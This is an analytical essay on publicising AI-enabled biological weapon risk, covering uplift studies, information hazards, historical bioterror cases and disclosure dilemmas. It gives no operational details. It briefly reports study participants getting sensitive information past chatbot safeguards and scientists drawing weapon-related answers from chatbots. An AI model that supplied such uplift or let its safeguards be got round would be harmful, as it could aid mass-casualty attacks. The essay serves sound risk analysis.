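# Warning the public about AI-enabled biological risk without spreading hazards or eroding trust

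## What is the public being warned about, and by whom?

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that AI tools make a deliberate or accidental biological catastrophe more likely or more severe. Most of the attention goes to the deliberate case, in which someone uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon. In 2025 several large AI developers began releasing models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice do this, and by September 2026 general news sites were publishing warnings about it. Few members of the public can check these warnings, which are based on tests of AI models, experiments with volunteers and expert opinion that do not all support the same conclusion.

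Part of the difficulty is that biology is dual use, because the same knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information used to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". Chivers (2026) repeated the remark in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, an article on the news site Semafor. A developer that removed everything a weapon-maker might want from a model would also remove much of what a vaccine laboratory needs.

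### Chatbots and design tools

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers two ways AI might add to biological risk. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the report.

Some warnings are about chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models trained on very large amounts of text. A chatbot can pull together scattered information, explain it at the user's level and suggest why an experiment failed. Most of the information is already on the internet. The worry is that a chatbot spares a novice much of the training needed to find and understand it, and supplies some of the tacit knowledge, or practical know-how, that people usually pick up only by working in a laboratory.

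The other route is through biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs new proteins, and the company lets only selected researchers use it. Many other tools are free for anyone to download, and one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. Someone still has to make and test each design, and many designs fail. For now, design tools therefore matter most when used by people who already have skills and equipment, whereas the fear about chatbots is that more people could try. The two routes are also starting to merge as developers add chat interfaces to design software, but nobody has measured well how much difference that makes to a beginner.

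Researchers want to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. A chatbot provides no uplift if a search engine would have answered the question just as well, however alarming the chatbot's answer looks. To measure uplift, researchers give one group AI access and another group only the internet, then compare results. They cannot ask either group to make a weapon, for legal and ethical reasons, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of making one.

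### The evidence in late 2026

The most quoted number in the debate comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions within their own specialities. The test has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images, and each requires picking out every correct statement from a list. The experts averaged only about 22%, although they had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could consult anything except an AI model or a colleague.

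A high score shows that a model knows things that matter in a virology laboratory. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model with a score near the top, cautions that the test does not measure the ability to carry out a misuse attempt from beginning to end. Results also depend on which test is used. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that all the models it compared beat the average human score on a set of virology troubleshooting questions. On a second test, about repairing faulty versions of common laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median scientist with a doctorate, including o3, the model behind the 94% figure.

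A model's knowledge does not necessarily reach the person using it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving biology novices difficult computer-based problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 had technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks either with or without AI. The headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. On the virology test, novices averaged 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts averaged 22%.

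These are large effects, though the groups were small and the participants knew which condition they were in. On one long virology task, AI access made no significant difference, perhaps because all the participants had already received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure counts people whose written comments gave no sign of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than if they had said it was easy. The participants did no laboratory work.

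*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots of the day, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stand in for steps in building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, helped pay for the trial. Each had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

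Only four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference well within chance. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through each one. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact, they estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

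Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result does not prove that chatbots do not help. The 1.4 also does not measure how much easier a weapon becomes, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks.

The computer-based study and the laboratory trial used models of much the same generation, so better models cannot explain why only one found a large effect. One explanation was that the main barrier is hands-on skill, which text cannot teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that frequent wrong advice from the chatbots was another cause. In one task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the chatbot group with choosing the right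 materials, but according to the notebooks, only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count.

Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified. This is a good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated, but the reanalysis did not test newer models with new novices in a laboratory. The reanalysis was a joint project of the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit whose staff also helped to write the virology test and the computer-based study. Much of the public evidence on chatbots therefore comes from a small group of organisations.

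The best-known result for design tools comes from Stanford, where a team reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), published on the news site Axios, described this as the first use of the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. Bengio and colleagues had already described AI design of a whole viral genome in February, with what they called an important caveat, that the virus infects bacteria and not humans. Axios did not mention the host in its sentence on the Stanford work. The achievement shows that AI can now propose a complete viral genome that works, but not that a model could do the same for a virus that infects people, or that anyone without a skilled team could use the design.

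Expert opinion is the last kind of evidence that warnings draw on. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, 111 people answered between late April and mid-July. For the main biological result, Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% believe AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. In the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, however, a speaker says that 70% believe it already does and another 33% believe it will within two to three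 years. Those two figures add up to 103%, so they cannot both be right if each person chose one answer. Bettelheim and Owens's lower reading, 70% in total, is safer to repeat.

The same speaker found more agreement in the survey than in most conversations with people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. A poll of security professionals shows how worried they are, which matters for policy, but it does not measure what the models can do.

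### Who warns, and in what form

Developers warn mainly through technical documents. They usually publish a system card with a new model, which reports its tested capabilities, risks and safeguards, and some also announce that the model has reached a certain safety level. These warnings tend to be hedged. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added protections in 2025 as a precaution, and OpenAI and Anthropic said they lacked definitive evidence that their models had crossed the relevant threshold. Developers also report misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It said the cases were "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude", but of serious dual-use research by groups linked to states of concern. Bettelheim and Owens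 quoted that sentence in a story that opened with warnings about AI destroying humanity.

Governments often speak through expert reports. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain initiated the review by Bengio and colleagues, which presents evidence without recommending particular policies. Bodies close to government are freer to make recommendations. In *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), published after a public meeting entitled "Pandora's Prompt", the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense describes the threat and calls for investment in disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures.

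Early in 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities warned in *Science* that training AI models on certain kinds of virus data could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. They also warned that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. The warning concerns biological design tools and the data used to train them, so a reader who has heard only about chatbots would misunderstand it.

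Most people learn about these warnings through journalists, who condense them. The Semafor item by Chivers briefly summarizes a Financial Times report that drew on interviews. It repeats an AI safety expert's prediction of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", a reference to an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in most software. The comparison is vivid, but readers can't tell from the item which route, experiment or kind of user the expert had in mind.

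### What the public already believes

Public opinion on AI and biological weapons is hard to gauge because pollsters usually ask about the subject as part of a broader question. The closest match is Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the polling firm Bullfinch Group conducted for the US advocacy group that September. It asked whether "in the next few years AI could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave as examples the development of biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons "or blackmailing users". Of the adults polled, 63% said yes, 17% said no, and 20% were unsure. Someone worried only about blackmail would have said yes, so the survey doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to help make a biological weapon.

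Other US polls measure the mood around the subject:

- Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security. Nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The question did not single out biology.
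- The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university ran itself, asked which was more concerning: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans came first, by 52% to 33%. In the same poll 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who issue many of the biological warnings.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania, asked what impact AI would have over the next ten years in 13 areas. Medical research and discoveries was the only one in which more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). It had no question on weapons.

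The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public more engaged with AI's risks, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Respondents expected AI to do more good in "biosecurity and pandemic prevention" than in any other area listed, and people with high incomes were even more hopeful. Specialists associate "biosecurity" with engineered pathogens, but respondents may well have thought of the next Covid-19 and faster vaccines. If so, their answer agrees with the Annenberg result and is little evidence of what they think about weapons. Even so, a warning about AI and biology will reach many people who expect the combination to do good.

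### How a warning can do harm

A public warning about AI-enabled biological risk can do harm by drawing attackers to the idea of a biological weapon or to the means of making one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own study, which they call a potential "attention hazard" and published without operational detail.

It can also leave listeners feeling that nothing can be done, so they stop thinking about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages centred on human extinction have failed to produce sustained public engagement with AI, partly because people avoid thinking about death.

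A warning can also turn people against biology and those who speak for it, including the scientists and health officials whose advice they would need in an outbreak.

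## Can talking about biological weapons attract attackers?

The term "attention hazard", which Zhang and colleagues applied to their own study, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which catalogues ways that true information can do harm. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. He sets false information aside because many of its dangers are obvious. The paper explains how a warning could attract an attacker, but it does not estimate how common such harms are or weigh them against the benefits of openness.

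### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts the hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be enough for someone able to work out the details alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to an especially potent idea or fact, even one that is already public.

Suppose a farmer keeps an orchard behind a locked gate. The lock's combination is data. Wading up the stream to avoid the gate is an idea, and a child who has thought of it no longer needs the combination. Then the farmer puts up a sign to ask people not to take the pears by the stream. Everyone in the village could already see the pears and the stream, so the sign gives away no secret. But a passer-by who reads it learns which fruit is worth stealing and which side the farmer can't guard.

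Someone who wants to do harm has many possible methods, most of them poor, and has to search for a good one. If the people who study defence keep talking about one kind of weapon, they do part of that search for the attacker. In Bostrom's example, a public debate focused on viral attacks may signal that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. As defenders get better at finding their own worst weaknesses, their conclusions become more useful to an enemy.

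A warning that AI could help a novice make a biological weapon can be an attention hazard even if it names no germ, method or product. A hostile listener can infer that specialists fear biological weapons more than other kinds, and that a tool he already has might do the part he thought was beyond him. Vivid wording can create a separate risk, which Bostrom calls an evocation hazard, by setting off a state of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

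### The al-Qaeda memo

The most commonly cited evidence that talking about biological weapons can attract attackers is a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atef, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. According to *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009), it was among the files on two computers that the Wall Street Journal reporter Alan Cullison bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that someone had stolen the computers from Atef's office. In the message, which included notes on a book about these weapons, al-Zawahiri wrote that despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew ..." by repeatedly worrying aloud that they were simple to make. In May 1999, the two men started a chemical and biological weapons programme with a budget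 of $2,000 to $4,000.

The attribution of the memo to al-Zawahiri depends on the files and on the seller's story. An early Fox News report, *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, said only that he had "apparently" written it, though later scholars treat it as his.

If he did write it, the memo is better evidence than a coincidence of dates. A founder of a weapons programme was privately telling a colleague what had drawn the group's notice, and he had no obvious reason to credit his enemy. Still, the remark is one sentence in a set of reading notes, and "these weapons" probably included chemical ones, since he also recommended reading on chemical warfare.

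Others explain al-Qaeda's interest differently. Pita and Gunaratna report that former CIA director George Tenet traced the group's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, concluded that al-Qaeda probably meant anthrax to achieve the effect of a nuclear bomb, because it doubted that it could get one. Bin Laden had called acquiring such weapons a "religious duty" in 1998, the year before the memo.

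These accounts can all be true. A group that already wanted to kill on a large scale may have turned to biology because Americans kept talking about it. The talk would then have influenced the choice of weapon rather than the wish to attack, as Bostrom's theory predicts. The memo does not show whether al-Qaeda would have made the same choice a year or two later anyway.

It is also unclear whose talk al-Zawahiri had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest it was "possibly" that of William Cohen, the US secretary of defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city. A photograph of that moment was allegedly found in Afghanistan. The passages that Pita and Gunaratna quote from the memo do not mention Cohen.

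By his own account, al-Zawahiri noticed the weapons because of the claim that they were easy to make, but al-Qaeda struggled to make them. Its first scientist never obtained the germ he needed, al-Zawahiri replaced him in 2000, and the invasion shut the laboratory before the group had a weapon. If American alarm drew al-Qaeda in, it led the group into a project that failed. But the failure wasted only a few thousand dollars, which did al-Qaeda little harm, and the next group drawn in by the same claim might be more competent.

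### Did officials advertise the weapon?

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, uses the memo to support a much larger claim. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2019), a chapter whose evidence runs to about 2009, he argues that "severely overheated discussion" in the United States provoked al-Qaeda's programme. He writes that if terrorists ever succeed with a biological weapon, much of the blame will belong to people who spent years explaining how useful it would be to them.

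Leitenberg argues that officials overstated what terrorists could do. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist called a biological attack inevitable within ten years, yet according to Leitenberg, no terrorist group had mastered even elementary microbiology. He blames officials' habit of presenting vulnerability assessments as threat assessments. A vulnerability assessment estimates how bad an attack would be if one took place, while a threat assessment examines whether anyone is trying to carry one out and is able to. In Bostrom's terms, publishing a list of vulnerabilities is a poor trade, because it could help a future attacker even if none exists yet.

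Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but a false claim that a weapon is easy to make can attract people in the same way. Exaggeration is also easier to fix, because a speaker can stop exaggerating without withholding anything the public needs.

The historical record supports Leitenberg less than his wording suggests. He quotes only the memo to support his claim that American talk "provoked" al-Qaeda. He also dates the group's anthrax effort from 1997, whereas Pita and Gunaratna have the programme starting in May 1999. If the earlier date is right, some of the work may have begun before Cohen's broadcast. Other groups came up with the idea of using biological weapons without a campaign of official warnings. The Rajneesh cult used bacteria to make people ill in Oregon in 1984, in a failed attempt to influence a local election, and Aum Shinrikyo tried and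 failed to make biological weapons between 1990 and 1993.

After 2001, American warnings grew louder and the government put $64 billion into biodefence. If alarm reliably attracted attackers, more groups should have tried, but Leitenberg himself found no public sign that any other international terrorist group had begun developing biological agents. This is further evidence against a strong, general effect, though it does not prove the warnings were harmless, because war and surveillance may have stopped groups that were tempted.

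### The anthrax hoaxes

Hoaxes are far more common than attacks, so they offer more evidence. The US CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* describes seven anthrax threats between late October and late December 1998, all of them hoaxes. In Indiana, a clinic received a letter that supposedly contained anthrax. The authorities held 31 people for about three hours, had them shower with soap and dilute bleach, and sent them to hospital for antibiotics. In California, a telephone threat against a federal building affected at least 1,200 people. The FBI examined more than 20 anthrax threats in that quarter, according to *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999), an article in a security magazine.

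Cohen's broadcast came about a year before this wave, but the timing does not show that it caused the wave. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) dates the rise in incidents and hoaxes from the 1995 Tokyo attack, and CDC did not investigate where the hoaxers got the idea. By the end of 1998, an American could have learned the word "anthrax" from officials, coverage of the Tokyo attack or news of an earlier hoax.

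Even so, publicity of some kind must have played a part. An anthrax hoax, unlike a real attack, works only if the person who opens the envelope has heard of anthrax and is afraid of it. The emergency response may also have encouraged imitators, since a single letter could bring out police, fire crews and people in protective suits. CDC judged that most of the recent hoaxes had not been credible enough to justify immediate decontamination or drugs.

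It is harder to tell whether publicity created new hoaxers or led people who already made threats to switch to anthrax. *Anthrax Scares*, a Firehouse article for firefighters, was subtitled "The Bomb Threat Of The 90s" and cited an estimate that each California incident cost taxpayers $500,000. If the same callers would otherwise have phoned in bomb threats, publicity changed the kind of threat they made and raised the cost of responding, but did not increase the number of people making threats. To find out, researchers would have to compare anthrax hoaxes with bomb threats in the same places over the same months.

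Letters containing real anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001, and the Anti-Defamation League's *Beyond Anthrax* (2001) describes "a wave of anthrax hoaxes and panics" alongside them. Some of the people police charged said they had been joking. The Southeast Missourian's *Anthrax hoaxes bring charges* reports on a Cincinnati man who said he had left white powder on his boss's desk as a prank, and a Colorado man whose powder turned out to be laundry detergent. Either joke is hard to imagine a year earlier, so the events of that autumn very probably caused this kind of hoax. But the attacks, the news coverage and the official statements all came at once, so nobody can isolate the effect of the statements. The FBI eventually blamed the letters on a government anthrax researcher, who already knew about anthrax without any public warning.

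Research on media contagion makes it plausible that coverage can prompt imitation. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips reported that suicides in the United States rose after newspapers put a suicide on the front page, and later researchers have looked for a similar pattern after mass shootings. The comparison fits hoaxes fairly well, since they need only an envelope or a telephone, but it fits biological attacks less well. The contagion studies concern reports of acts that people have already carried out, by means that many others have, whereas a warning describes something that has not happened and that few people could do.

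Researchers can also detect a small rise in suicides because suicides are common, but biological attacks are far too rare for that. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, counts only a few dozen since 1970. Even if there were one attack a year, a warning that raised the rate by 5% would add one every 20 years, which no statistical method could distinguish from chance.

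### The case for speaking anyway

One reply is that the idea is already public. Governments have planned for biological attacks for decades, and the news already covers the possibility of AI-enabled ones. Bostrom calls it a mistake to conclude that further discussion of a public idea can do no harm, because repetition makes the idea more salient. But the effect presumably shrinks with each repetition, so one more article on a subject that has been in the news for months should add less than the speech that first put it there.

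Another reply is that people who become interested in biological weapons rarely make much progress. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus, 1998; later extended to the end of 2000) surveys more than 270 alleged cases. Carus classes 54 of them as terrorist, and could substantiate only 27 of those 54. The largest group of cases had no identifiable culprit, and almost all the confirmed cases in that group were anthrax hoaxes. Carus found ample evidence that some people wanted to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the ability.

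AI could weaken this reassurance. The harm from attracting one more person depends on how likely that person is to succeed, and the tools described in the warnings might raise those odds. If chatbots give novices little practical help, as in the 2025 laboratory trial, then drawing attention to biological weapons still does fairly little harm. If newer models help much more, each person a warning attracts becomes more dangerous, but the case for warning people also becomes stronger.

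In 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor and accused him of trying to prepare a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the New York Times, whose report appears in The Star, that the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online. Google said it did not know enough to comment. If the accusation is true, a would-be attacker turned to a chatbot, but that does not show that the chatbot helped him more than a search engine would have. Nor does it show that a warning about AI gave him the idea, since people ask chatbots about almost everything.

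Staying silent about the threat also carries risks. Carus criticises apocalyptic predictions, but he also blames the habit of dismissing the danger for US intelligence's failure to notice Aum Shinrikyo, a group openly hostile to the United States. US intelligence also initially underestimated how far al-Qaeda's biological programme had advanced, according to a 2005 official commission cited by Pita and Gunaratna. This did not mean that al-Qaeda was close to a weapon, but agencies can't judge how close a group is unless they monitor it.

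Trying to keep an idea secret can also draw attention to it, because an enemy who discovers the effort may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and other scientists who test chatbots for dangerous answers told the New York Times that they worried about giving attackers a road map. They kept some details back, but spoke because they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. Google said that its newest models no longer answered the "more serious" of the scientists' questions. The scientists wanted this kind of improvement, although Google might have made it without any publicity.

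### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose attackers make N attempts over some period and each does h harm on average, so the expected harm is N × h. A warning increases the number of attempts by a fraction a, but it also leads people to prepare, which lowers the expected harm per attempt by a fraction d. Expected harm is then N(1 + a) × h(1 − d). The warning leaves expected harm unchanged when (1 + a)(1 − d) = 1, or a = d/(1 − d).

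The figures in this table are invented and show only how the formula behaves.

| Fall in harm per attempt (d) | Rise in attempts that cancels it out (a) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

With d at 5%, a warning that raises attempts by 2% lowers total harm by about 3%, while one that raises attempts by 10% increases total harm by 4.5%. The break-even condition doesn't depend on N or h, so two people can disagree about how likely a biological attack is and still agree on whether a particular warning is worthwhile.

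In the model, the extra attempts are assumed to be as dangerous as the rest. But people who get the idea from the news may be less capable than those who found it themselves. If they do half as much harm per attempt, the break-even rise when d is 5% doubles to about 10.5%. Better AI tools could narrow the difference in capability. A warning also attracts attention on the day it appears, while a new vaccine or outbreak detection system can take years, so a warning that reduces the danger over a decade could still increase it in the first year. The value of a could also be negative, if news of better defences deters attackers.

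Nobody has measured a or d for any public warning about biological weapons, or the capabilities of the people such warnings attract. The al-Zawahiri memo is a reason to think that a can be above zero, but it doesn't show how far above. Defenders of a warning have more control over d, which depends on whether officials, companies or the public do anything useful in response. If they don't, d is zero, and a warning that attracts even one extra capable attacker has done more harm than good.

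## What should a warning leave out, and who should decide?

The contents of a warning can change both sides of the break-even calculation. Naming a germ or a weak point in a defence can make an attempt more dangerous, while giving the right facts to a hospital, a DNA supplier or an AI company can make it less dangerous. Often the same fact can do both. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) uses three disputes among biologists to show how poorly existing security practice handles this problem. That practice developed around materials, which a laboratory can lock up and count, but information can't be recalled once it is published.

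### Three disputes among biologists

In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had made a mouse virus able to kill vaccinated mice. The virus is a relative of smallpox, and some readers feared that an attacker could use the result to defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another team might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without expecting the result. Most others gave their views only after the paper was in print. Critics saw only danger in it. Another group at the same institution said the team should never have tried the experiment because the outcome was predictable. Other experts were grateful, because the paper showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

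The dispute over bird flu began in September 2011, shortly before publication, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that his team had made H5N1 influenza spread between mammals in the laboratory. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not pass reliably from person to person. Fouchier called the new version "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and the story soon made headlines. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result.

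That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, voted unanimously that the journals should print both papers only without the information needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that authorised researchers would still get the full details. Supporters of full publication replied that people who monitor bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for, though an attacker would have wanted to know them too.

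A few months later the board reversed itself and recommended full publication. Its members had come to think the work less dangerous than it first seemed, but one of them, Ken Berns, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international system for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function* explains that under a 1985 directive the US government could only leave fundamental research open or classify it, and it could hardly classify work that scientists had already done in the open. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

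In the last of the three cases, the scientists censored themselves. In 2013 a team reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they believed no existing antitoxin could neutralise. At their request, the journal let them leave out the genetic sequence. This kept the sequence from attackers, but also from most of the laboratories that might have developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Secrecy had made the false alarm harder to correct and left the discoverers with few competitors. A later commentary, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, called it unethical to impede rivals for "personal, professional, or commercial motives". A scientist who withholds data may be sincere about safety and still gain from withholding it, which is one reason not to leave the decision to the discoverer alone.

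No list of forbidden topics would have prevented all this. US rules on dual-use research applied to seven kinds of experiment on a set of listed organisms, and Lewis and colleagues point out that hazardous work can easily fall outside them. Even a treaty can spread a dangerous idea. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that they considered the weapons useful and started its own programme.

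Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers try to predict, before starting a project, whether it will produce hazardous information. If a dispute breaks out just before publication, attackers learn from it which findings experts fear, whatever the editors decide. The paper also recommends that researchers estimate how much the information would help particular people, both well-meaning and malicious, and then disclose it in the way that most disadvantages attackers relative to everyone else. That might mean checking who gets access, or leaving a possible misuse unstated so that only specialists are likely to recognize it.

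Working out who benefits from a published detail takes the most thought. Many dangerous projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest one to find is the most hazardous to publish. It may be a practical technique rather than a scientific result. The number and skill of possible attackers also matter. A few capable states probably already know any easily discovered fact, so if they are the worry, publishing it mainly helps defenders. But if the worry is a large number of unskilled people, most of them might never find even an easy fact on their own. Warnings about chatbots mostly concern unskilled people, so the fact that experts already know a detail is a poor reason to include it.

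### The milk-supply paper

Analysis can cause the same trouble as the experiments Lewis and colleagues wrote about. In 2005 Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu modelled what would happen if terrorists poisoned the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper and scheduled it for late May. Then the US Department of Health and Human Services asked the journal to pull it, a request that ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called unprecedented. The journal took the paper off its schedule on 27 May but published it about four weeks later. The Scientist reported that the journal printed the text "as originally accepted".

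The objection surprised Wein. He told CBS News that he had met officials from the department, the White House and the dairy industry the previous autumn to discuss the work. One official had asked for the paper, and when Wein heard nothing back he assumed there was no problem. The government therefore had months to raise its concerns quietly, but raised them just before publication.

The Academy and the department each had a case for making the decision. The Academy had the scientific expertise and control of the journal, and it maintained that the paper told terrorists nothing new. The department would have to deal with an attack. Its spokesman said in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* that if the consequences were dire, they would fall on the department, not the Academy. The dairy industry also wanted a say. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the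 Food Supply*, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association supports a formal system for vetting such papers. He argues that a publisher who considers only what terrorists already know overlooks the disturbed or misguided person who copies something from the news.

Detlefsen has a point about copycats, and it fits what Lewis and colleagues say about unskilled attackers. But he also counts frightening consumers away from milk as a harm that could justify restricting information. A vetting board that accepted this could suppress warnings because they were bad for business.

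The request to withhold the paper probably brought it more readers. Detlefsen says that more than 500 newspapers carried the story. Fewer people asked whether the paper was right. Milton Leitenberg, the arms control scholar who criticised exaggerated official warnings, found "an extraordinary degree of uncertainty" in its estimates. Detlefsen says that two studies contradicted one of its main assumptions about milk, but concedes that neither was public. If he is right, the industry was faulting Wein for an error that publishing those studies might have prevented.

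### The unilateralist's curse

In each of these disputes, any one of several people could have released the information without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this makes harmful releases likely even when everyone means well.

Suppose ten people all know a detail that would do more harm than good if it came out, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 65%. For N people who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

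| People who hold the detail | Chance of release if each errs 10% of the time | Chance of release if each errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% |
| 50 | 99% | 64% |

The detail comes out in this example even though nobody is reckless or selfish, because the most optimistic person decides for all the others. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues mention that this happens regularly in the news media, since a story needs only one outlet willing to run it.

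The 65% holds only if the errors are independent. If all ten people relied on the same adviser and would make the same mistake together, the chance of release would fall back to 10%. AI also makes N hard to know. Only a few laboratories could have produced the bird flu results, but anyone who asks the same chatbot similar questions may get a similar answer, and these people have no way to find one another.

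### What shared review can repair

If the ten people decide by majority vote, at least six of them have to be wrong before the detail comes out. With independent errors of 10%, the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. That is far below 65%, but it depends even more on independence. Ten reviewers with the same training and blind spot will all vote for the same mistake, and the risk is 10% again. A review panel therefore gains more from adding someone who thinks differently, such as a police officer or a hospital planner, than from adding another virologist.

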